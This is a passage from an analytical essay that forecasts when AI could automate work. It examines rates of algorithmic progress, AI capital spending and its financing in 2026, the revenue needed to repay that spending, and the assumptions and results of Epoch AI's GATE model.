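Small changes before 2030 shift this date a lot, because each order of magnitude that developers miss during the fast period takes seven to ten years to gain afterwards. The example's figure for 2030, about 3×10^30 FLOP, is fifteen times what Epoch thought likely to be possible and slightly above the top of its range for a network of sites. If the largest run in 2030 uses only 2×10^29 FLOP, the median moves to between 2048 and 2057.

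If algorithms improve 3-fold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude) regardless of how fast physical compute grows, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year and rises from 10^27 to 10^32 in a little over four years. The median date is then 2029, before the slowdown in physical compute begins. This is 11 to 16 years earlier than in the calculation that uses the same threshold and chips but leaves out algorithmic progress.

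### Measuring algorithmic progress

An algorithm's "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers can estimate it by tracking how much compute the best methods need over time to reach a fixed level of performance. They can also fit a statistical model to many published systems, separating the effect of compute from the effect of publication date. Ho and colleagues used the second method in 2024 on hundreds of language models and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

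Newer models had better algorithms, but they were also bigger and used more compute, so the statistical approach can attribute gains from scale to algorithms. One attempt to correct for this, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high.

Other estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6-fold for modern models, but uses a conservative 10-fold for total growth in effective compute, which includes hardware and spending. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the low end, a participant in the 2023 dialogue, apparently Erdil, guessed one doubling a year. The estimates probably differ partly because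 they measure different things. Measuring the compute needed to predict text equally well leaves out improvements that developers make after the text-prediction stage of training.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that published rates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude. In his model of AI speeding up AI research, learning the true rate would settle more of the uncertainty than learning everything else combined. The rate matters much less in the running example, where the median is 2030 if algorithms improve 2-fold a year, 2028 if they improve 6-fold and 2027 if they improve 60-fold. Whether algorithms keep improving at any of these rates once compute growth slows has a larger effect, moving the date by more than a decade.

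### Whether the gains depend on scale

Erdil expects software progress to slow along with compute growth. He held this view in 2023, and in April 2025 he gave two reasons for it. Researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms, and most of the important innovations seem to work only at large scale. If so, it is a mistake to treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier that grows every year regardless of compute. Erdil, who had worked on several attempts to measure software efficiency, also thought the concept was still poorly understood.

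Gundlach and colleagues tested the claim about scale most directly. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time to measure how much more compute it needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined reduction was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer. Even after adding other innovations from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

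They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. But a Transformer without the components invented since 2017 improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those components help by about the same factor at every size tested. Gundlach and colleagues found that one other gain depends on scale, the one from switching to DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against data.

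An extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute could explain a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady yearly progress may therefore come from these two innovations, which became more valuable as developers bought more compute.

If training runs keep growing but nobody invents anything, algorithms still seem to improve when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against a modern Transformer. A forecaster who states the threshold in terms of 2025 algorithms has already assumed Transformers, and should not count their growing advantage over LSTMs again. Excluding the two big innovations, algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2023 was only a factor of about 2.6, or 0.07 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48.

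But there are good reasons not to take 0.07 as the future rate. Using it assumes that nobody will find another innovation as important as the Transformer. It leaves out improvements in data and in splitting text into tokens, because Gundlach and colleagues considered those estimates too uncertain. It also covers only the first stage of training, so it misses the methods behind reasoning models. The extrapolation is also very long, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Other researchers disagree about the effect itself. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, in which changing the architecture or the training method hardly affected how fast models improved with scale, and one from 2021 in which Transformers pulled ahead of LSTMs at recognizing speech.

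The experiments also support a weaker claim than Erdil's. Most of the innovations tested did not depend on scale, and the Transformer, which did, was already useful in tiny models. Even when innovations depend on scale, progress need not stop when compute stops growing. An innovation that works only above 10^28 FLOP would still work for a developer whose training runs had leveled off at 10^30. Erdil's point about experiments is a better reason to expect a slowdown after 2030, but the slowdown would still be gradual because the stock of chips available for experiments would keep growing for years.

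The table shows what each treatment does to the running example, with physical compute growing as before.

| Algorithmic progress | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 to 2045 | 2057 to 2070 |
| 0.07 orders of magnitude a year | 2035 to 2037 | 2047 to 2051 |
| 0.48 a year to 2030, then slowing in proportion to compute | 2029 | 2036 to 2039 |
| 0.48 a year throughout | 2029 | 2033 |

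Erdil's argument corresponds most closely to the third row, where it leaves the median unchanged. If algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, this delays only the dates that fall after the slowdown, in the cases where full automation needs more than roughly 10^33 FLOP. The median changes only if the slowdown comes early or the threshold is high. For example, if training runs reach only 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030, the median is still about 2030 when algorithms improve independently of compute, but between 2034 and 2037 when their progress depends on it. Getting 2045 from this example requires assuming almost no algorithmic progress or a much higher threshold.

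## Checking whether the money for more compute can be found

The running example assumes that training compute grows 5-fold a year until 2030 and slowly after that. Whether the fast growth can last that long, or longer, depends partly on money. In any year,

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Compute per dollar has historically grown about 30% a year, so a flat budget buys about 30% more compute each year. Compute can grow faster than that only if the budget rises. Companies can pay for the increase from profits, by borrowing or by selling shares, but lenders and shareholders want a return, so customers eventually have to buy enough AI services to cover the cost.

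### What the largest buyers are spending

The four largest buyers of compute are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. By the Financial Times' count, their capital expenditure was about $410 billion in 2025, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance, which rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 and $745 billion in July, and was $720 to $740 billion by the end of October. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

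Forecasts for the next two years cover different sets of companies. The 2026 figures for JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs are calculated from the growth each bank expects.

| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | large and small cloud companies, including leased data centers | $980 billion | $1.58 trillion | $1.81 trillion |
| JPMorgan | everything related to AI | over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion | about level |
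| Goldman Sachs | the largest cloud companies | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | |
| Moody's | the four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | |
| Market consensus | the four and Oracle | $772 billion | $1.13 trillion | |

The JPMorgan and Goldman figures come from Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), and Morgan Stanley's from 张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！*, a Chinese report on the bank's research. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) is the source for Moody's, and the consensus comes from *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of research by the rating agency Fitch.

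All of the forecasts show large growth in 2027, but in the two that extend to 2028, growth slows to 14% or stops. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028, according to 文 (2026) in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. Spending would then slow two years earlier than in the running example. But analysts' forecasts have been too low so far. 赵 reports in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* that analysts have raised their combined forecast for 2026 and 2027 by 66% since the start of 2026. Morgan Stanley has since raised its 2027 estimate to $1.66 trillion, excluding leases, according to *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026).

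### Cash, debt and shares

Until recently, the largest buyers could pay for their data centers out of profits. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google, Meta and Amazon together had a shortfall of $45.2 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left.

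The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. According to *KI-Anleihen*, the four and Oracle issued less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024, then $108 billion in 2025 and about $277 billion in 2026 by 11 November. The 2026 bonds equal 36% of the companies' expected capital expenditure for the year, though some of the money may be spent on other things. For the whole AI industry in 2027, JPMorgan expects $450 billion of investment-grade bonds and roughly $95 billion of riskier or securitized debt, together 39% of the spending it forecasts.

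Borrowing on this scale is getting more expensive. In early November, Meta paid 2.2 percentage points more interest than the US government on a 30-year bond, compared with about 1.3 points more on a similar bond in April. JPMorgan thinks debt markets are near capacity and that companies will have to provide $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from their own cash flow. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

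The largest companies could still borrow much more, and Moody's thinks most of them can absorb the extra debt. It puts their adjusted debt at about $770 billion, but this figure mostly leaves out their $2.8 trillion of commitments, including about $1 trillion of data center leases that have not started.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

Much of the new capacity is for a few AI developers, whose own finances are less secure. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July it planned to spend $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In its July presentation, OpenAI also projected that it would burn $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030.

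In December, The Information reported that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast (*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion to $105 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it is not about to run out (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse*, 2026). But if the July total still holds, it will have to find at least another $130 billion by 2030. It has already had trouble raising money. It cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $15 billion of that.

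Anthropic is in a better position. Its compute costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026), and it raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November. By the New York Times' count, its commitments total up to $807 billion over about a decade, or about $81 billion a year, though some are conditional. If compute stays at 55% of revenue, Anthropic needs about $147 billion of revenue a year to pay for it, a little over twice its annualized third-quarter revenue.

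The weak point is that Anthropic has to pay for much of this capacity even if no one uses it, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

### How soon spending would reach $10 trillion a year

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil supposed that in 20 years the world might spend $10 trillion a year on data center compute, which he called generous. That amount is about a tenth of current world output.

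The following is arithmetic, not a forecast. If the four companies' spending kept growing 77% a year from $725 billion in 2026, it would be

- $1.3 trillion in 2027
- $2.3 trillion in 2028
- $4.0 trillion in 2029
- $7.1 trillion in 2030
- $12.6 trillion in 2031

At that rate, the four companies' spending would pass $10 trillion after about 4.6 years. The consensus forecast is already for slower growth, with spending rising 43% to $1.04 trillion in 2027.

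Erdil's supposition requires much slower growth, since spending has to rise by only 15% a year to get from $725 billion in 2026 to $10 trillion in 2045. Financing is therefore a much bigger problem for a forecast that compute will keep growing at its recent pace until the early 2030s than for a forecast of full automation in 2045.

Raising spending from $725 billion to $10 trillion multiplies it by about 14, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. In the running example, that adds only 11 percentage points to the chance that compute is sufficient, before counting better chips or algorithms.

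### The revenue needed to repay one year's spending

This calculation applies the assumptions Goldman made for a similar estimate, which 赵 describes, to the $725 billion planned for 2026. Under these assumptions, about 70% of the money buys chips, servers and networking equipment that last five years. The other 30% buys land and buildings, whose cost Goldman spreads over 15 years. A gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build and about $0.84 billion a year to run. The owners keep 35% of revenue as operating profit, enough for a 15% return after tax.

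| Annual item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $725 billion × 0.7 / 5 | $101.5 billion |
| Land and buildings | $725 billion × 0.3 / 15 | $14.5 billion |
| Running costs | $725 billion / $42 billion × $0.84 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Total cost | | about $130 billion |
| Revenue needed | $130 billion / 0.65 | about $200 billion |

So the 2026 spending requires about $200 billion of revenue a year for five years. The annual figure rises to about $305 billion if the chips last only three years, and falls to about $175 billion if they last six, as Alphabet assumes for its servers in its accounts.

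OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate they take in about $107 billion a year between them, which is just over half of what is needed, and only part of it goes to the owners of data centers. But the owners also have other AI customers and use some of the equipment for their own products. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the same quarter. That figure includes ordinary hosting, and it also includes payments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to the developers' revenue would count some money twice.

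Each later year's spending requires additional revenue. If spending stayed at $725 billion a year, by the fifth year owners would be paying for five years' worth of equipment and would need about $1 trillion of revenue a year. If spending were $10 trillion a year, they would need about $14 trillion a year. That is 70% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays for work that people could do remotely. Revenue could hardly support $10 trillion of annual spending unless AI had already taken over much of that work, or much physical work too. Before then, investors would have to fund the spending in the expectation that automation was close.

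### Whether revenue will be enough

The best reason to expect enough revenue is that each unit of compute already seems to bring in more than an adequate return requires. The 15% return that Goldman uses requires about $11.6 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt. Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out chips brings in about $22.9 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice as much. If prices stay close to current levels, whether revenue is sufficient depends mostly on whether owners can keep their data centers busy. Cloud orders suggest that they can. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of unfilled cloud orders in mid-2026, 152% more than a year before. Goldman calculates that to earn 15% on what they spend in 2026 and 2027, the three companies need revenue in 2028 to 2030 equal to about 59% of those orders.

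Customers are also spending more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year and its operating income more than tripled. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told investors, "We can fund this plan".

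The best reason for doubt is that much of this evidence depends on the same few customers. A large part of the cloud orders comes from AI developers that can pay only while investors keep funding them. If OpenAI cannot raise money, the companies that built data centers for it lose revenue while they still have to repay their own debts. Current rental prices may not last either. In December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If the rental price per gigawatt halved, owners would earn no more than Goldman's 15%, even if their chips lasted five years.

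The older businesses that pay for the expansion are slowing too. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, partly because its AI answers bring in less advertising. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11%, the slowest rate since the company began reporting it separately in 2022.

For the spending already planned through 2027, the optimists have the better case. Goldman estimates that the six largest builders of AI data centers need about $470 billion of revenue a year by 2028 to 2030, a little over four times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. If AI developers had to supply all of it and passed on 55% of their own revenue, as Anthropic did, their revenue would have to double every year for three years, which is fast but slower than their recent growth. The optimists' case is much weaker after 2027, because Goldman expects another $4.14 trillion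 of spending in 2028 to 2030 and its calculation does not include the revenue needed to repay it.

### Delays that more money does not remove

Buyers have already booked nearly all the AI memory that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz. A grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. As long as supply is fixed, higher spending mostly raises prices, so capital expenditure can grow faster than the compute it buys.

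Delays in getting power matter more than its price. Gas turbines for on-site generation have gone from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt since the early 2020s, 张 reports. The increase adds about $2 billion per gigawatt, only 5% of Goldman's $42 billion. But GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out until 2029. On Goldman's assumptions, a gigawatt's worth of chips and servers loses about $5.9 billion of value a year, so leaving them idle for a year while waiting for power would cost a company nearly three times as much as the rise in turbine prices.

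A spending slowdown caused by shortages can also be mistaken for a loss of confidence. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Three paths for spending in the 2030s

In the first path, revenue keeps pace with spending, which continues to grow rapidly. Jassy's forecast and Morgan Stanley's estimated returns of 25 to 50% support this for the next few years, but neither implies growth of 77% a year into the 2030s.

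In the second path, lenders and shareholders stop covering the shortfall, and spending can grow only as fast as the companies' cash flow. Moody's warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually have this effect. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the combined revenue and profits of seven large technology companies both grew by about 20% in the year to the third quarter, so 20% a year is a reasonable growth rate for this path. JPMorgan expects less growth. It forecasts $7 trillion of spending from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which is the same as its forecast for 2027 alone.

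In the third scenario, revenue disappoints and investment falls. Capital Economics comes closest to predicting this, and Fitch expects spending to peak in 2027 and companies to reassess it in 2028 and 2029. Erdil mentions the end of the dot-com boom as a precedent for a sudden slowdown. If spending fell by 10%, better chips would more than make up for the lost compute, so the example below assumes that spending halves, which is far worse than Capital Economics expects.

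All three paths start in 2028 with spending of $1.8 trillion a year and a largest training run of about 10^29 FLOP. The paths are identical before then because companies have already raised much of the money; JPMorgan's strategists write that "funding in 2027 is really for 2028". After 2028, training compute grows with total spending and a 30% annual gain in compute per dollar, and leading developers no longer increase their share of the world's chips. The dates are calculated from the running example's threshold of 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP. In the first two date columns, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of physical compute, and in the last they do not improve.

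| Spending after 2028 | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | 50% chance by, no algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 77% a year to $10 trillion, then level | 2030 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Grows 20% a year to $10 trillion, then level | 2032 or 2033 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Halves, then level | 2038 | 2051 | 2056 |

The first two paths give the same later dates because both reach $10 trillion by 2038, and after that only chips and algorithms improve. How quickly spending reaches $10 trillion matters only if the threshold is fairly low. If spending levels off at $1.8 trillion, close to what JPMorgan expects, the median is 2035 or 2036.

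A financing slowdown delays the median by two to eight years if algorithms keep improving along with compute. With this threshold, the median stays before 2045 even in the severe bust.

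## Spreading the requirement across tasks

Developers already sell AI that writes code and answers customers' questions, though none has a model that can do all remote work. A single compute threshold leaves out this partial automation, because it assumes that AI can automate nothing until training compute reaches R and everything afterwards. The omission affects funding as well as dates, because if AI can take over easier tasks long before the hardest ones, the extra output can help pay for the compute that the hardest ones need.

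Davidson's 2023 model gave each task in the economy its own compute requirement. Epoch AI's GATE, initiated by Erdil and released in March 2025, does the same. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How Close Are We to AGI?*, Erdil said Epoch built GATE because Davidson's model used fixed rules to set how much the economy invests, and these rules gave unreasonable results at extreme settings. GATE instead uses a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to make households as well off as possible over time.

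### From compute to a share of tasks

GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy by difficulty and uses three numbers to work out how many of them AI can do. The first is f₀, the share that machines can already do at the start. The second is the compute threshold R (the paper calls it T). The third is Davidson's FLOP gap, Δ, the number of orders of magnitude between the compute at which further automation begins and the threshold. For a model with effective training compute C, the share of tasks AI can do is

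- f₀, if C is below R / 10^Δ
- f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log10 C − log10 R + Δ) / Δ, if C is between R / 10^Δ and R
- 1, if C is above R

Suppose R is 10^36 FLOP, the gap is eight orders of magnitude and machines can do 5% of tasks at the start. Further automation then begins at 10^28 FLOP. A model trained with 10^30 FLOP has covered two of the eight orders, so it can do 0.05 + 0.95 × 2/8, or about 29% of tasks. Each further factor of ten adds about 12 percentage points.

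The appendix of *GATE* gives these defaults and ranges:

| Input | Default | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | computing's share of world output, and a study of automation from 1987 to 2017 |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance still to cover | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | predictions of automation over the next decade |

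The "distance still to cover" from the largest training run at the start of 2025, which the paper puts at 5×10^25 FLOP, to the threshold is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default gap is therefore about 6 orders of magnitude, and the range is roughly 4 to 9. With the default gap, further automation begins at about 4×10^30 FLOP, and each order of magnitude beyond that adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated.

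The evidence for the gap is weak, as the paper admits. The paper has automation begin at about 10^30.5 FLOP because some studies predict that AI could automate a lot of work within a decade, and training runs would reach that size after a decade of compute growth at the rate the paper assumes. The default gap is therefore mostly a prediction about the mid-2030s converted into FLOP. Because the gap is defined as a fraction, further automation also always begins above the largest training run of early 2025, however low the threshold.

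The default threshold is based on Cotra's estimates, which she stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts algorithmic gains only from 2025, and the paper mentions no conversion. It cites a rate of progress for language models of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, five years of better algorithms would lower the threshold from 10^36.5 to 10^34.5 FLOP.

### Gradual or sudden automation

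If the gap is zero, AI automates nothing more until it can do everything. A wide gap spreads automation over a wide range of compute, but how many years that takes depends on how fast compute is growing at the time. In the running example, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year until 2030, a rate that would cross GATE's default gap in five years. After 2030, if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to chips, growth falls to between 0.17 and 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and crossing the same gap takes 24 to 35 years.

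Two forecasters who agree on the FLOP gap can still disagree about whether automation will come as a shock or gradually over a working lifetime. Erdil's view that scaling will slow around 2030 implies that any tasks left by then will be automated slowly, unless AI earns enough to sustain the scaling.

### Using more inference compute on harder tasks

A developer can also get more out of a model by running it for longer, for example by having it reason at length or produce many solutions and pick the best. GATE treats this as a substitute for training. If a model uses ι times the usual inference compute, it performs as though its training compute were

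C × ι^(1/m)

The default for m is 2, so 100 times the inference compute has the same effect as 10 times the training compute. This substitution is limited because a model that is too small for a task will fail at it however long it runs. GATE's default limit on ι is 100,000, equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

In the worked example, this would let the model trained with 10^30 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^32.5, raising the share of tasks it can do from 29% to 58%. But a task that ideally needs a model with ten times the training compute takes 100 times as much compute to run on the smaller model, and the hardest tasks within reach take 100,000 times as much.

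Under GATE's defaults, a task at the 58% mark needs at least about 2×10^20 FLOP a year to match one human worker, less than 1% of what an H100 chip can do in that time. If the task needed 100,000 times as much, matching one worker would take roughly 600 H100s, which would cost about $18 million at the paper's price of $30,000 each. Hardly any employer would pay that, so many of the tasks between 29% and 58% would be automatable in principle but still done by people.

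The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, asked for a clearer justification of this trade-off. GATE assumes that larger models need less compute to run hard tasks, yet developers usually charge the most per token for their largest models. Both can be true if larger models solve problems more directly and so use fewer tokens. But in GATE, the minimum compute needed to run a task depends only on the task, and the planner uses the largest model for everything, including tasks that a small one could do with less compute. According to the paper, this should make little difference.

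### What partial automation does to output

How much the economy gains from automating some tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, so extra accounting is useless without extra nursing. If it is below one, tasks are complements, and the tasks that remain scarce limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect.

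GATE expresses the elasticity σ through a substitution parameter, ρ = (σ − 1) / σ. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. Total labor input is

(average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI do between them. Output is proportional to labor input to the power 0.65 times capital to the power 0.35.

An upper bound follows from these equations, though it is not a result the paper reports. Suppose AI does a share f of tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and the people who did them spread themselves evenly over the rest. Because ρ is negative, the automated tasks drop out of the average. Each remaining task gets 1 / (1 − f) times as many workers as before, and compared with an economy that has automated nothing,

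labor input rises by a factor of (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) = (1 − f)^−2.54

With capital fixed, output rises by that factor to the power 0.65, or (1 − f)^−1.65. If the displaced workers can't switch tasks, output rises by a factor of only 1 / (1 − f).

| Share of tasks automated | Labor input, workers switch | Output, workers switch | Output, nobody switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
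| 50% | 5.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 2-fold |
| 70% | 21-fold | 7.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 45-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | about 120,000-fold | about 2,000-fold | 100-fold |

The last tasks to be automated severely limit output. Even with unlimited free labor on 90% of tasks, output can't rise more than 45-fold until AI can do some of the other 10%. Each halving of the share left to people multiplies this limit by 3.1, so going from 98% to 99% automation raises it by the same factor as automating the first half of the economy.

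But the effects are large well before full automation. If the world took ten years to automate half of all tasks and got the full 3.1-fold gain, output would grow by about 12% a year, more than twice the 5% that Erdil and Barnett used as a sign of acceleration. The larger output would also make compute easier to finance. Spending $10 trillion a year on compute would take a tenth of today's world output, but only 3% of an output 3.1 times as large.

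The same formula gives a rough limit on how much automating all remote work could raise output, a limit that full labor automation doesn't have. Erdil and his co-founders estimate that jobs people could do from home account for about 41% of American wages. If those jobs also make up 41% of tasks, automating all of them raises output at most 2.4-fold if the displaced workers can move into physical jobs, or 1.7-fold if they can't.

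These figures are sensitive to ρ. At −5, the low end of GATE's range, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 1.7-fold and automating 90% raises it 6-fold. At −0.2, the high end, the same shares raise it 15-fold and about 8,000-fold. The default value is also only a rough match for what ρ represents, because it comes from a survey of how easily capital and labor replace each other in the American economy, rather than how easily one task replaces another.

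The formula gives the maximum increase in output for a given amount of capital, since AI labor is never free or unlimited. But capital would not stay fixed for long. If it grew in proportion to output, output would eventually rise by as much as labor input. With half of all tasks automated, that would be a 5.8-fold increase instead of 3.1-fold.

### What GATE's default runs predict

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in GATE's default run the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The four largest buyers of compute planned to spend about 3% of that in 2026. World growth in the model reaches 23% a year in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% a year requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks.

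Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, call the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible". In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts said the 23% figure astonished them.

Epoch said in its announcement of *GATE* that even under conservative assumptions, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that the model's default settings give full automation in perhaps 10 or 15 years, with considerable economic effects after three or four. Counting from 2025, full automation would come between 2035 and 2040.

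GATE's endpoint comes 5 to 10 years before the 2045 date Erdil gave in April 2025, and 15 to 20 years before the date he gave in March, when GATE came out. The real difference is larger, because Erdil's dates were for remote work, while GATE's endpoint covers every task that could hold back the economy, including physical ones.

### Why GATE's dates come before Erdil's

Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not the institute's forecasts. Erdil thinks the model is useful mainly for showing people when their beliefs don't fit together. For instance, someone might hold views on software progress, chip production and investment without noticing how early a date they together imply. A forecaster who rejects that date then has to say which input is wrong.

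Erdil himself rejects several of GATE's assumptions, most obviously the one about spending. The model's planner knows that full automation will pay off and immediately invests a fifth or more of world output in AI, whereas Erdil expected real investors to reach their limit by about 2030. OpenAI was then forecasting revenue of $100 billion a year by 2029, which he thought was far too little to start the feedback from output to investment that drives GATE.

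He also doubted that software progress matters as much as GATE assumes. Researchers measure it on tasks like recognizing images and predicting text. In the 1990s they could have measured rapid progress in chess programs too, but those measurements would have been little help in judging how close anyone was to general intelligence. If today's gains are even partly like the gains in chess, he said, the effect is the same as raising the compute threshold.

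The next calculation separates the effect of these inputs from that of the planner's spending. It keeps GATE's default threshold of 10^36.5 FLOP but uses the growth of chips from the running example, with algorithmic progress that slows in proportion to compute after 2030.

| What counts toward the threshold | Full automation becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Training compute only | 2070 to 2090 |
| Training compute and better algorithms | 2044 to 2051 |
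| The same, plus the maximum inference compute | 2034 to 2037 |

Erdil's date of 2045 falls in the middle row, though there is no sign that he calculated it this way. With the maximum inference compute, the dates are as early as GATE's, even without the planner's enormous spending. But on those dates AI could do the hardest tasks only at up to 100,000 times the normal running cost, so automation that employers would pay for comes later.

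In the middle row, AI could do about 45% of tasks in 2030. Erdil clearly did not expect that, since he forecast so little AI revenue by then. His date is compatible with a model in which AI automates tasks one after another, but he must think the easy tasks are harder to automate than GATE's defaults suggest, or that employers will be slow to hand them over.

Finally, GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate everything. Erdil doubts this, and changing the planner or the FLOP gap would not account for that doubt.

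### The planner's foresight

Golub thought GATE's planner was a reasonable place to start, even though nobody directs the world economy. In standard theory, complete and competitive markets reach the same result as a planner, apart from side effects on others that investors ignore. He thought the obvious next step was to add those distortions to the model. Some would lower investment, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their research, while others would raise it, because companies ignore the risks they impose on everyone else and may overspend to win a monopoly.

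Epoch built three optional add-ons to deal with some of this. One makes research appear less rewarding than it is, one makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and one stops workers from switching tasks. Potlogea and Ho turned on all three, with investors giving a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and exceeded 30% around full automation. Investor uncertainty and undervalued research together cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still over $16 trillion a year.

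Potlogea and Ho suggest reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation or heavy taxes, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and conformism. They also acknowledge that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. On balance, they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence against the model. Lenders were already charging Meta more in 2026 to finance a small fraction of what the planner would spend. It's also easier to believe that the model gives its planner too much knowledge than that every investor is wrong by a factor of thirty or more.

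### One list of tasks, ordered by difficulty

GATE uses a fixed list of tasks. Golub pointed out that automation may create new ones, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs designed by AI. New tasks could slow growth in the middle of the transition by adding to the work that only people can do. They are a weaker objection to full automation, since an AI system able to do everything people can do could also learn the new tasks.

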